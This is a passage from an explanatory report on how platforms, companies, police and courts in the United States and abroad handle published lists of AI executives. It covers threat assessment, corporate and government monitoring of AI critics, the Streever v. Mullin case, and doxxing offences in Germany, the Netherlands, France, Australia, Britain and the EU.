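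A San Francisco detective can therefore send X a link to a list of executives' addresses and point out that it breaks X's rules. An attorney general who demands that a platform remove a page accusing the same executives, and mentions that the platform might face charges, has probably broken the law. Requests between these two examples are harder to judge, particularly when the person asking also regulates the company. If officials believe a list is a true threat, it is safer for them to charge its author and let a judge decide. This limit on pressuring platforms does not apply to AI companies, because they are private firms.

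### Hosts, app stores and payment firms

A list on its own website doesn't need a social network, but it does need companies to host it, register its domain name and protect it from attack. Many of these firms have their own rules. GitHub stores software and also hosts simple web pages. Its *Doxxing and Invasion of Privacy* policy forbids posting physical addresses, and its *Threats of Violence and Gratuitously Violent Content* policy covers glorifying violence. App stores and payment firms can do more damage with a single decision, because there are fewer of them. ICEBlock lost its only means of distribution when Apple removed it, and Shopify closed Harr's shop.

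This power is useful against a site devoted to harassment, but the companies that hold it know little about the content they are judging. A payment processor considers the complaint and the risk to its business, and it has no moderators trained to tell a satirical "most wanted" deck from a call to kill. It also gains almost nothing from keeping a controversial customer.

Removed lists tend to come back. In 1999, soon after the Oregon verdict, the internet provider MindSpring shut down the Nuremberg Files, and copies appeared on other servers. Karin Spaink, a Dutch writer who did not share the site's views on abortion, posted one to defend free speech. In September 2022 the security company Cloudflare, citing an immediate threat to life, dropped Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users had published people's personal details and harassed them. The forum soon returned with the help of other firms.

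A list of 20 names and addresses is a few lines of text, so anyone who has seen it can save it and post it again. Platforms can block exact copies of a known image or video, but a user can get around this by retyping, reordering or photographing the list. A well-publicised removal may also lead more people to look for the list.

Removal can still reduce the danger. Google lets people ask it to drop search results that show their home address. The page stays online but is much harder for a stranger to find.

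## How far may companies and police monitor critics?

Platforms and courts can act only on what somebody has published, not on a planning list kept private, so companies and police also look for signs that someone is preparing an attack. In the United States, both may read almost anything critics post in public. Officials break the law if they threaten or punish people for lawful speech, and in September 2026 a federal judge found that immigration officials had probably done so over an angry email. Private companies face far fewer limits than officials do.

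### From hostile words to preparation

Security staff and police use threat assessment to judge whether someone is moving towards an attack. The method grew out of the Secret Service's study of assassins. Few attackers threaten their target first, so an analyst who only collects threats will miss most of the dangerous people.

Threat assessment usually starts with a report, such as a strange letter or a call from a worried relative. The analyst asks whether the person has a grievance against someone in particular and whether it is taking over their life, then looks for preparation, such as buying a weapon, travelling, watching a home or writing a farewell message. In 2012 Reid Meloy and colleagues sorted such signs into eight "warning behaviours". One is leakage, or telling a third person about the plan. Another is "last resort" behaviour, which shows that someone thinks he has run out of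 time or alternatives. Preparation counts for more than anger because many people are angry at AI companies and very few travel to an executive's street.

Daniel Moreno-Gama's alleged conduct shows that the clearest warning signs can come late. His posts about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" were public before the attack but could have been a tasteless joke. His trip from Texas to Altman's home, which Fortune (2026) describes from the court documents, was much stronger evidence, but only to someone who knew about it. He allegedly emailed his document to his former college on the day of the attack.

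There is little research on how accurate the method is. An FBI study of 63 active shooters, published in 2018, found that most had planned for at least a week and that more than half had revealed their intentions to somebody. But, like the studies of assassins, it looked only at people who had attacked. Meloy and colleagues later compared 33 attackers with 23 people who had worried the authorities but never attacked. Planning and last-resort behaviour were among the signs that distinguished the two groups. This is better evidence, but the groups were small, and because the 23 had already worried the authorities, the comparison doesn't show how well the method would work on the general public.

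Because attacks are rare, false alarms are unavoidable. Suppose that 50,000 people post angrily about AI executives and one of them will attack. A method that catches nine attackers in ten and wrongly flags one harmless person in 100 would flag about 500 harmless people, and might still miss the attacker. That may be tolerable if an analyst then reads a few more posts, but it is much harder to defend if armed agents visit the people flagged.

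A higher threshold for reporting users to the police also carries risks. According to Mother Jones (2026), OpenAI staff debated telling the police about a ChatGPT user, but the company's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of "credible and imminent" risk. They banned the account. Eight months later, in February 2026, the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Local police already knew about other worrying behaviour, so a report from OpenAI might have given them information they lacked, though nobody can know whether it would have prevented the shooting.

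### What Anthropic and other companies collect

The best-documented corporate system is Anthropic's. Boguslaw based his September 2026 investigation mainly on a job advertisement and a podcast interview with two of the company's security managers. One of them, Keon Ellison, said that Samdesk, which Anthropic pays to detect risks, alerted it to a protest near an executive's meetings. The organisers had moved the protest forward, and Anthropic had about an hour to plan another route and bring the executive in through a hotel's service entrance.

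The company also keeps files on individuals through its person-of-interest process. The job advertisement asks for someone to "identify, assess, track, and investigate" threats including terrorism, crime and activism. In the podcast, a security manager said the aim was "proactive and predictive and preventative threat engagement", which he considered suitable for protecting high-value targets. Anthropic didn't answer Boguslaw's request for comment.

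Boguslaw objects that this amounts to policing crimes before they happen, without due process, and treats dissent as a danger. He also points out that Anthropic had refused earlier in the year to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* quotes the technology writer Brian Merchant mocking a company that needs real-time surveillance to help its executives avoid the public.

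The evidence supports part of this criticism. Tracking where a crowd will be is ordinary security work that a museum or a visiting politician would also do. Listing activism beside terrorism is more troubling, because an analyst who follows that wording could open a file on someone for organising lawful marches. Boguslaw's reporting does not show that Anthropic has done so. The published facts do not establish the criteria for entering someone into the person-of-interest process, how long a file is kept, or who sees it.

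AI companies may also report too many users to the police. The man who told Claude that he had Dario Amodei "in his sights" was not arrested or charged. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for Anthropic because it could face serious liability if it stayed silent and a crime followed. But he warned that AI companies have more reason to over-report as the public comes to hate them.

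Little is public about how OpenAI tracks protesters, as opposed to its own users. Other companies can buy such monitoring. In an August article, Boguslaw (2026) described three firms that sell it:

- RANE, a corporate intelligence company, offered a federal energy regulator a report on "anti-technology sector sentiment" in March 2025. In a webinar in May 2026, its analysts discussed protests by artists, environmentalists, unions and laid-off workers.
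- Kroll, an investigations firm, advertises "risk intelligence" on activism and labour tensions to data centre operators.
- Liferaft, which belongs to the security company Securitas, scanned thousands of posts about AI executives and data centres. It warned of a shift from personal frustration to "coordinated rhetoric".

All three profit when clients are worried. Liferaft's warning is also a weak signal, because coordinated rhetoric is what any successful campaign produces.

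### The FBI's warning about chief executives

In February 2025 the FBI circulated an assessment of the "heightened threat" to chief executives after Brian Thompson's murder. The transparency group Property of the People obtained it through a freedom of information request. In *FBI Becomes Rent-A-Cops for CEOs*, the journalist Ken Klippenstein accused the government of using the assessment to treat anger at corporations as terrorism.

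Klippenstein's best evidence is the FBI's own examples. One was a post threatening to shoot a chief executive "before I pay that light bill". He found what appears to be the original, a joke with no likes, posted in reply to a video of a house covered in Christmas lights. Another post named health insurance executives under the words "copycat killers identified". He reads it as calling the executives killers, the more natural meaning, although a security officer who saw it days after the murder had some reason to check. In both cases the FBI apparently looked at the words without their context, which American courts have treated as essential since *Watts*.

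The rest of his criticism goes further than the passages he quotes. In them the FBI described "lone actors, unaffiliated with specific ideological groups", which is close to the opposite of alleging a terrorist movement, and conceded that their posts often fell short of federal prosecution. The terrorism label in his article comes from the FBI director, Kash Patel, and Attorney General Pam Bondi, who were talking about attacks on Tesla cars and property. He also objects that agents gave local police posts by a music company's former employees that did not meet the federal standard for prosecution. The posts included altered images of their former chief executive and references to Thompson's murder. Threat assessment is meant for cases like this, where former employees have a grievance against one named person, so a local check seems reasonable.

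### The domestic terrorism directive and "anti-tech extremism"

On 25 September 2025 President Trump signed NSPM-7, a memorandum that tells the FBI-led Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate and disrupt organised political violence. The memorandum, *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (White House, 2025), cites Thompson's murder. It lists "organized doxing campaigns" and trespass among the acts that should be domestic terrorism priorities, and names anti-capitalism as one of the "common threads" behind the violence. It also directs the Treasury and the tax authorities to look for who funds the violence.

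The memorandum does not mention AI and creates no new crime. It describes organised doxing as exposing details "with the explicit intent" of encouraging harassment or violence, so a list of executives without addresses would not fit that description. Domestic terrorism is not itself a federal offence. Craig Missakian, the US attorney in San Francisco, said he would treat the attack on Altman as domestic terrorism, according to Fortune (2026), but the charges were for explosives and an unregistered firearm.

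Investigations can harm critics even when no one is convicted. Protesters who lock an AI company's doors commit trespass, but under Trump's memorandum NSPM-7 an agent could now investigate the group that organised them, and its donors, as a terrorism matter. The ACLU of D.C.'s *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025) accuses Trump of adding nonprofits and activists to his list of internal enemies. The law firm DLA Piper's *NSPM-7* (2025) treats the memorandum as a new enforcement risk for the firm's clients.

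It is less clear whether the government has a formal category for opposition to technology. Citing a May 2026 Wired report, Boguslaw wrote that federal agencies had begun circulating memorandums on "anti-tech extremism". The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (2026) describes the same report as covering notices from local intelligence agencies. The difference matters because an official FBI category could influence investigations across the country more than a phrase in local bulletins could. Klippenstein also obtained State Department documents in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio told staff that the department was watching "militant anti-tech and eco-terrorist movements".

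*Beyond Misuse*, an article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, applies Mauro Lubrano's research on anti-technology extremism to AI and argues that AI is creating conditions that have historically come before political violence. But police cannot use a theory about why violence may rise to identify which critics are dangerous.

### The Philadelphia bulletin

Police concern about violence can extend to lawful protest. In a December 2025 bulletin obtained by The Intercept, the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a "fusion center" in the Philadelphia police department that shares intelligence among agencies, warned that violent extremists were probably interested in attacking AI data centres. Its analysts admitted they had no specific information about plans in the area, yet they listed "disruptive First Amendment activity", calls for boycotts and "extensive criticism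 of higher utility bills" as signs of increased threat.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in some of the posts, users of local sites had gone beyond complaining about utility bills and talked about burning data centres down or visiting them with explosives. Four months after the bulletin, someone fired at the home of an Indianapolis councillor and left a note against data centres, so the analysts were right that the issue could lead to violence. But complaints about utility bills would not have helped anyone find the gunman. A Gallup poll found that seven in ten Americans oppose having a data centre nearby, so that opposition is useless as a warning sign.

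A police spokesman, Sergeant Eric Gripp, said such assessments provide "situational awareness" and do not treat lawful speech as criminal. The civil rights lawyer Paul Hetznecker told The Intercept that the bulletin portrayed protected activity as more dangerous, and he worried that closer police scrutiny could discourage debate. The Brennan Center's findings support his concern. It found that fusion centers have long produced flawed analysis and monitored protected activity, and that their reports probably contributed to heavy-handed policing.

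### Streever v. Mullin

On 26 January 2026, two days after federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, David Streever of Rochester, New York, emailed Todd Lyons, the acting head of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In the email, which he sent under his real name, Streever compared Lyons to the Nazi official Reinhard Heydrich and predicted that Lyons's conscience would torment him until his "last day on Earth".

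ICE did nothing for five months. On 23 June two agents went to his house and gave his wife a "WARNING NOTICE" stating that he might have broken federal law. It asked him to "discontinue" his behaviour and cited the laws against threatening officials and publishing their addresses, though his email contained no address. Two nights later another agent came looking for him at the New York hotel where he was staying with his seven-year-old daughter. His wife had not told the agents which hotel. These details come from his complaint, *Streever v. Mullin* (2026), which he filed on 6 July against the homeland security secretary and other officials.

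Streever claimed that officials had used the threat of prosecution to coerce him into silence, and that they had retaliated against him. James Harr lost his own retaliation claim because a police commissioner's public criticism was not enough to support it. A doorstep visit from agents with a written warning of prosecution is much harder to dismiss as mere criticism.

The Department of Homeland Security defended the investigation by citing rising threats against officials, according to NPR's *Judge blocks DHS from acting against a man over a harsh email* (2026). That is a legitimate concern, and a harsh message can be the first sign of a fixation. But the government never argued in court that the email was a threat it could prosecute. It also said it had closed the investigation in late June, before Streever sued.

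On 15 September Judge Rudolph Contreras ruled that the government had probably violated the First Amendment, and barred it from relying on the notice or sending Streever similar threats while the case continues. He wrote that the pursuit of Streever "practically shouts" that prosecution could follow if Streever kept speaking, according to the Free Speech Center's *Federal court says ICE threatened critic by serving him with 'Warning Notice'* (2026), an account by Streever's lawyers. Contreras also refused to dismiss the case and gave the government 14 days to appeal, Sundaram (2026) reported in *An ICE critic's email prompted a visit to the man's NY home*.

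The order is preliminary and protects only Streever. It does not stop police from visiting people at home. An officer who visits someone who sent a hostile message to an AI executive, asks a few questions and leaves would be in a stronger legal position than ICE, particularly if the visit came within days of the message.

ICE accused Paigelynne Gonyea of Syracuse, who also received a notice, of publishing an agent's address on Instagram, and the department declared on X that she had committed a federal crime. The statute it relied on requires an intent to threaten, intimidate or bring about violence. The department left that requirement out of the passage that Streever's complaint quotes.

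### Data, searches and private monitoring

Most monitoring never leads to a visit, and people who are only watched have little chance in court. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the Army's surveillance of civilian political activity because the plaintiffs claimed it discouraged them from speaking out but showed no specific harm. A Philadelphia blogger who knows that analysts read the blog would probably lose for the same reason.

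The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, does not stop police from reading public posts. It gives more protection to private data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location history. Basic account details are easier to get. According to Streever's complaint, a man emailed an ICE lawyer to plead for an Afghan asylum seeker. Five hours later, Google told him that the Department of Homeland Security had demanded his account information with a subpoena that its officials can issue without a judge. Agents came to his home about two weeks afterwards. The department withdrew the subpoena after he challenged it, so no court ruled on it.

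The Fourth Amendment binds a private company only when it acts for the government. AI companies can therefore scan their users' chats for threats under their own terms, though a company that searches a particular user's messages at a detective's request may become the government's agent. Federal law lets communications providers voluntarily give police a user's messages in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. If that law covers chatbots, which is not settled, it would have allowed Anthropic to share the rifle messages.

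Privacy law barely restricts a company that watches public protest. California residents can ask large companies what personal information they hold about them, but the law excludes what people have made public themselves. The state's attorney general has said that conclusions a company draws about someone count as personal information even if they are based on public facts, so an activist might be able to demand to see a risk rating the company gave them. Secretly recording a private meeting is usually illegal in California, and employers generally may not spy on their workers' union activity.

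### How to narrow the monitoring

The case for early warning is strong because the worst attacks tend to come from people who never send a threat. But reading critics' posts is a poor way to find someone who posts nothing. Relatives, colleagues, gun sellers and guards are more likely to notice him, and they will report him more readily if they trust the police not to overreact. The police could also lose allies by monitoring lawful groups, because members of a protest movement are among the first to hear a fellow member talk about violence.

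Some safeguards already exist or have backing from lawmakers and civil liberties groups, while others follow from the cases above:

- **Suspicion of a crime.** Federal rules already forbid police intelligence databases that receive certain federal funds to record a person's political views without reasonable suspicion of a related crime. Applying the same test to general bulletins would have removed boycotts and utility bills from Philadelphia's list.
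- **Outside oversight.** A July 2026 report from the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2026), which accuses the administration of persecuting its opponents, demands the overdue report on domestic terrorism that the law requires it to give Congress.
- **Separate records.** A company can track the time and place of a protest without recording who attends, and open a file on a person only for a threat or a sign of preparation. It can also set a date for deleting the file.
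- **Original words.** A company that reports someone to the police should hand over the messages, so that officers can judge the joke or the threat for themselves.
- **A proportionate response.** Officials should have grounds to believe that a message is a true threat before they warn its author of prosecution. ICE agents need only think that someone "may" have broken the law, and in Streever's case they used that power against an email the government never called a threat in court.

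## How do countries outside the United States treat such lists?

Germany, the Netherlands, France and Australia punish people for publishing someone's details in a way that endangers or menaces them, even if the publisher makes no threat and asks nobody to act. Most such lists are lawful in the United States. Britain has no such offence but has broader terrorism laws, and European Union law makes platforms answer reports that American law lets them ignore. Germany's offence is the most relevant because its parliament wrote it with "enemy lists" (*Feindeslisten*) in mind.

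### The German offence

In June 2019 a far-right extremist shot dead Walter Lübcke, a regional official from Angela Merkel's party. A website called Nürnberg 2.0 Deutschland had listed him among people who should be put on trial, much as the Nuremberg Files had listed American abortion doctors. German federal police had known about the site since at least 2011 but thought they had no power to act against it. The list may have played no part in the murder, since the killer had heard Lübcke defend taking in refugees at a public meeting in 2015 and had collected information on public figures himself.

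German law used to not cover most such lists, because they contained neither a threat of a particular crime nor a call for one. Section 126a of the Criminal Code, in force since 22 September 2021, now covers such lists. Federal police had counted 27 enemy lists by July 2021, according to the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2021).

Prosecutors have to prove that the defendant spread someone's personal data publicly, at a meeting or by distributing content. They must also show that the way the defendant did this could expose that person, or someone close to them, to the danger of a crime, and that the circumstances indicate it was meant to. The crime must be a felony or an unlawful attack on the person's body, freedom, sexual self-determination or valuable property. The risk that readers will send rude messages would not usually be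 enough. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the data were not generally accessible, and a court can impose a fine instead.

The details of one person are enough for this charge, and a name alone counts as personal data. Sharing a list purely in private is generally lawful, but emailing it to several people can count as distribution. A German prosecutor could therefore have considered the charge for the document that Daniel Moreno-Gama allegedly sent to his former college, if that version included the names.

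The offence does not apply to reporting on current events or history, research, teaching, art, civic education, resistance to unconstitutional movements or similar purposes. The research service gives the example of an association publishing its investigations into extremists.

A German court asks whether publication creates a danger from other people, and it does not need to find that the author claimed any connection with them. In the case of the abortion doctors' posters, Judge Kozinski thought American law could not go this far.

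### Criticism of the law

The dispute in 2021 was partly about what the law should protect. The government's bill treated enemy lists mainly as a danger to public peace, while critics said they chiefly violated the rights of the people named. The liberal Free Democrats proposed moving an existing data protection offence into the Criminal Code instead. That offence covered only data that were not generally accessible and required an intention to harm. Opponents replied that freely available data can also put people in danger, which is the main argument for American laws against publishing officials' addresses.

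Two criminal law professors, Hoven and Rostalski (2024), called for the law's repeal in *Diskursverbesserung durch Diskursverkürzung*. They accept that lists can frighten people into silence, and cite a Ukrainian company's online list of "enemies of Ukraine", which includes German journalists. But they argue that a reader who attacks someone decides freely to do so, and that someone who lists public facts has only gathered what the attacker could have found himself. They also think the law's two limits are weak, because almost any list on a controversial subject could provoke somebody, and judges will infer the list-maker's intention from the same circumstances that made the list seem dangerous.

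Their strongest evidence is a case from Cologne. In summer 2022 a man posted 24 quotations on Twitter in which politicians, celebrities, journalists, doctors and institutions had attacked people who refused COVID-19 vaccination. One journalist wrote about hunting them with a blowpipe. A few hours later the man linked to a website that collects such remarks and gives their authors' names and sources. Prosecutors charged him under section 126a, and the local court refused to hold a trial.

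The Cologne regional court reversed that decision. It cited the heated debate at the time, his like-minded followers, and the website's references to "perpetrators" and its comparison with fascism, which the judges took to imply that readers might physically resist. They found sufficient intent because he had apparently thought crimes possible and accepted the risk. That is close to the recklessness standard in *Counterman*, except that the risk in Cologne was that strangers would commit crimes.

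The regional court's order decided only that there was enough suspicion for a trial, but its reasoning is alarming, because every quotation was something the speaker had chosen to say publicly. By the same reasoning, someone could stand trial in Germany for a page that quoted 20 AI executives on the risk of human extinction and called them perpetrators. Hoven and Rostalski also accuse the justice system of a double standard, because they found no prosecutions of people who had insulted the unvaccinated. That complaint is weaker, because a joke about a blowpipe is far from criminal and their search was not a systematic count.

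### Journalists and a darknet site

In May 2023 police near Frankfurt searched the homes of two journalists from Sabah, a Turkish newspaper that supports President Erdoğan, on suspicion of the same offence. The investigation reportedly concerned articles that revealed where Cevheri Güven, a Turkish journalist in exile in Germany, lived. The exception for reporting did not prevent the searches, which Hoven and Rostalski cite as proof that the law gives the state too much power over the press. But Güven was also a journalist, with good reason to fear strangers at his door, and a law that never applied to newspapers would have given him no protection against Sabah.

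In the most serious case, which involved much more than a list, police in Dortmund arrested a German-Polish man, Martin S., in November 2025 on suspicion of terrorism financing, giving instructions for a serious act of violence and dangerous dissemination of personal data, according to AP's *Man arrested on suspicion of calling for attacks on German politicians* (2025). He ran an anonymous darknet site called "Assassination Politics", a name an American essayist gave in the 1990s to a scheme for paying anonymously for murders. The indictment of 20 March still included the personal data charge, according to osna.fm's *German Prosecutors Indict German‑Polish Citizen for Terrorist Financing Over Darknet Hate Platform*.

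In June 2026 a court in Düsseldorf sentenced a man to three years in prison. Prosecutors had wanted five. He had published "death sentences" against politicians and asked for cryptocurrency to reward their killers, though nobody paid. His targets reportedly included the former chancellors Angela Merkel and Olaf Scholz. Arab News' *German court jails man over online 'death lists' of politicians* (2026) reports convictions for terrorist financing and for instructions on attacks and explosives, but does not say whether the judges also convicted him of an offence involving personal data. The verdict could still be appealed.

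The other charges alone would have justified his arrest, so the case is poor evidence that Germany needed section 126a. The offence probably matters most in less extreme cases, where it gives police grounds to search a home and identify an author before anyone attacks. The Cologne and Sabah cases show that police and prosecutors also use that power against people who have not called for violence.

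### The Netherlands, France and Australia

The Dutch offence, in force since 1 January 2024, punishes anyone who obtains, spreads or provides identifying details in order to frighten a person, cause them serious nuisance or seriously hinder them in their work. The maximum sentence is two years, or higher if the victim is, for example, a politician, judge, police officer or journalist. The purpose requirement is the press's main protection, because a reporter who publishes a name to inform readers does not meet it.

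Because merely obtaining the details can be a crime, Dutch police could in principle act on a private planning list that would be lawful in the United States and not covered by section 126a in Germany. They would still need proof of its author's purpose. The part of the law about hindering someone's work poses the greatest risk to campaigners. Someone who posts a researcher's private number so that hundreds of people will call it during a product launch might be guilty even if every caller is polite.

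France acted after the murder of Samuel Paty, a teacher near Paris who had shown his class caricatures of Muhammad. In October 2020 a pupil's father posted messages and a video naming Paty and his school, and an Islamist activist helped spread the accusations. Nine days after the campaign began, an 18-year-old who lived about 80 kilometres away paid pupils to point Paty out, then beheaded him.

The Paty case is much better evidence that naming someone can lead to their murder than any recent American case, because Paty was an obscure teacher and his killer had no connection with the school. In December 2024 a Paris court sentenced the father to 13 years in prison and the activist to 15 for taking part in a terrorist association. Both appealed.

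A French law of August 2021 makes it a crime to reveal information about someone's private, family or professional life that allows others to identify or locate them. Prosecutors must prove that the author intended to expose the person or their family to a direct risk of harm, and that the author could not have been unaware of that risk. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of €45,000, or five years and €75,000 if the victim is, for example, a public official, a journalist or a child. Journalists have no general exemption, so they have to rely on the requirement that prosecutors prove this intent.

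It probably would not have saved Paty. Police intelligence officers had written a report on the dispute four days before the murder, so they mainly lacked an understanding of the danger. French legislators also tried to create a separate offence of provoking the identification of police officers on duty, which journalists feared would stop them from filming police violence. The Constitutional Council struck it down in May 2021 because it was too vague.

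Australia's offence is the broadest of the three. Since December 2024 it has been a crime to publish people's personal data, including names and photographs, online in a way that reasonable people would regard as menacing or harassing. The maximum sentence is six years in prison, or seven if the publisher targets a group because of a characteristic such as race or religion. Prosecutors need not prove that the publisher intended harm, but under the general rules of Australian criminal law he must at least have been reckless about whether the publication was menacing or harassing.

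The offence has no exemption for journalism. The government's view was that responsible reporting is neither menacing nor harassing, so a reporter depends on a jury's opinion of the story. That judgment can be hard, as the case that prompted the law shows. In early 2024 pro-Palestinian activists published the details of hundreds of Jewish writers, artists and academics from a private WhatsApp group, and some of them received threats. The activists said the messages showed members organising complaints against critics of Israel. The members' fear and the public interest in the messages could both be genuine.

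### The United Kingdom

British law matters to the AI industry partly because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Britain has no general doxxing offence, so the author of a list can be prosecuted only for some other crime. Since January 2024, the Online Safety Act has made it an offence to send a message that conveys a threat of death or serious harm if the sender intends a reader to fear that the threat will be carried out, or is reckless about whether a reader will. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Soliciting murder carries a maximum of life in prison.

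British terrorism law can apply much earlier. Under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, collecting or recording information likely to be useful to a terrorist carries up to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the collector planned an attack, but the defendant can plead a reasonable excuse, which under the current statute can include journalism or academic research. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, limited the offence to information that by its nature calls for an explanation. That excludes a telephone directory but might cover a file of executives' home addresses and daily routines.

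The prosecution would also have to show a link with terrorism. British law defines terrorism as serious violence, or the threat of it, meant to influence a government or intimidate a section of the public for a political or ideological cause. An attack meant to frighten AI developers into stopping their work could meet that definition. A separate offence covers publishing information about police officers, soldiers and intelligence staff that a terrorist could use.

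Older laws have worked against organised campaigns. In January 2009 an English court jailed the British leaders of the campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences for conspiracy to blackmail, with sentences of up to 11 years. The prosecution focused on the demand that companies cut ties with Huntingdon or suffer more attacks, so it did not need a law against publishing addresses.

Since March 2025, the Online Safety Act has also required platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and to remove such content swiftly once they know about it, though the general duty sets no deadline in hours. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In August 2025 the forums 4chan and Kiwi Farms sued Ofcom in a US federal court, arguing that it had no authority over American speech.

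### What EU law requires of platforms

The Digital Services Act has applied to hosting services across the European Union since February 2024. When someone reports a list, the service must acknowledge the report, consider it in a timely and careful way, and tell the person its decision and how to challenge it. If it removes the list, it must give the author reasons. Large platforms must give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", expert organisations that national regulators approve. A service that learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the police.

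The EU's Digital Services Act sets no fixed deadline for removing illegal content. A host loses its protection from liability if it knows that content is illegal and does not act quickly, so a clear report puts pressure on it to act. Section 230 removes that pressure in the United States. Fines under the act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The first, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned its paid verification badges, its advertising records and researchers' access to data rather than threats.

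The act leaves each country's criminal law to define which lists are illegal, so a platform might have to block a page in Germany but could leave it up in Ireland. Platforms can also remove too much, because they rarely face consequences for wrongly deleting a list. The list's author can complain to the platform and then to an independent dispute body, a process James Harr could not demand when he lost his accounts.

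Under the EU's terrorist content regulation, which has applied since June 2022, a national authority can order a host to remove terrorist content or block it throughout the EU within one hour. If the host has never had an order from that authority, the authority must normally give it 12 hours' notice of the procedure first. Systematic failure to comply can bring a fine of up to 4% of the host's worldwide turnover. An executive on a list has to persuade the police or another authority to issue the order.

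The regulation covers material that incites or solicits terrorist offences, threatens to commit them or gives instructions for weapons or attacks. It exempts journalism, research, art and education. It would not cover a bare list of addresses but would almost certainly cover a document like Terrorgram's "List". Civil liberties groups objected that the one-hour deadline leaves no time for a judge to review an order and encourages companies to rely on automatic filters.

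### A list posted from America

A platform that receives a valid European report or order can usually comply by hiding the page from European users. An American author's page then stays visible in the United States, and readers in Europe can often still reach it through a virtual private network, which disguises their location. The platform may instead delete the list everywhere under its own rules.

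European prosecutors would struggle to prosecute an author who stays in the United States. Extradition normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and publishing a list is usually not a crime in the United States unless it threatens someone or solicits a crime. American courts are also reluctant to enforce foreign limits on speech. In 2000, a French court ordered Yahoo to stop French users from reaching auctions of Nazi objects. A judge in California held that the First Amendment made the order unenforceable in the United States, though an appeals court later dismissed Yahoo's case on other grounds.

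People who publish a list from abroad face a greater risk if they travel to a country whose law prohibits it. In 1999 German police arrested Frederick Töben, an Australian who had published Holocaust denial on a website hosted in Australia, while he was visiting Germany. The Federal Court of Justice ruled the next year that German law applied to his site. Later rulings have applied German law more narrowly to material uploaded abroad, and it is unsettled how far section 126a extends to it. People in Europe who repost an American list cannot argue that they acted abroad, and neither can a European member of a protest group who helps to compile one.

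The US government has begun to resist these rules as well. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and two were the heads of HateAid, a German organisation that helps victims of online abuse and acts as a trusted flagger.
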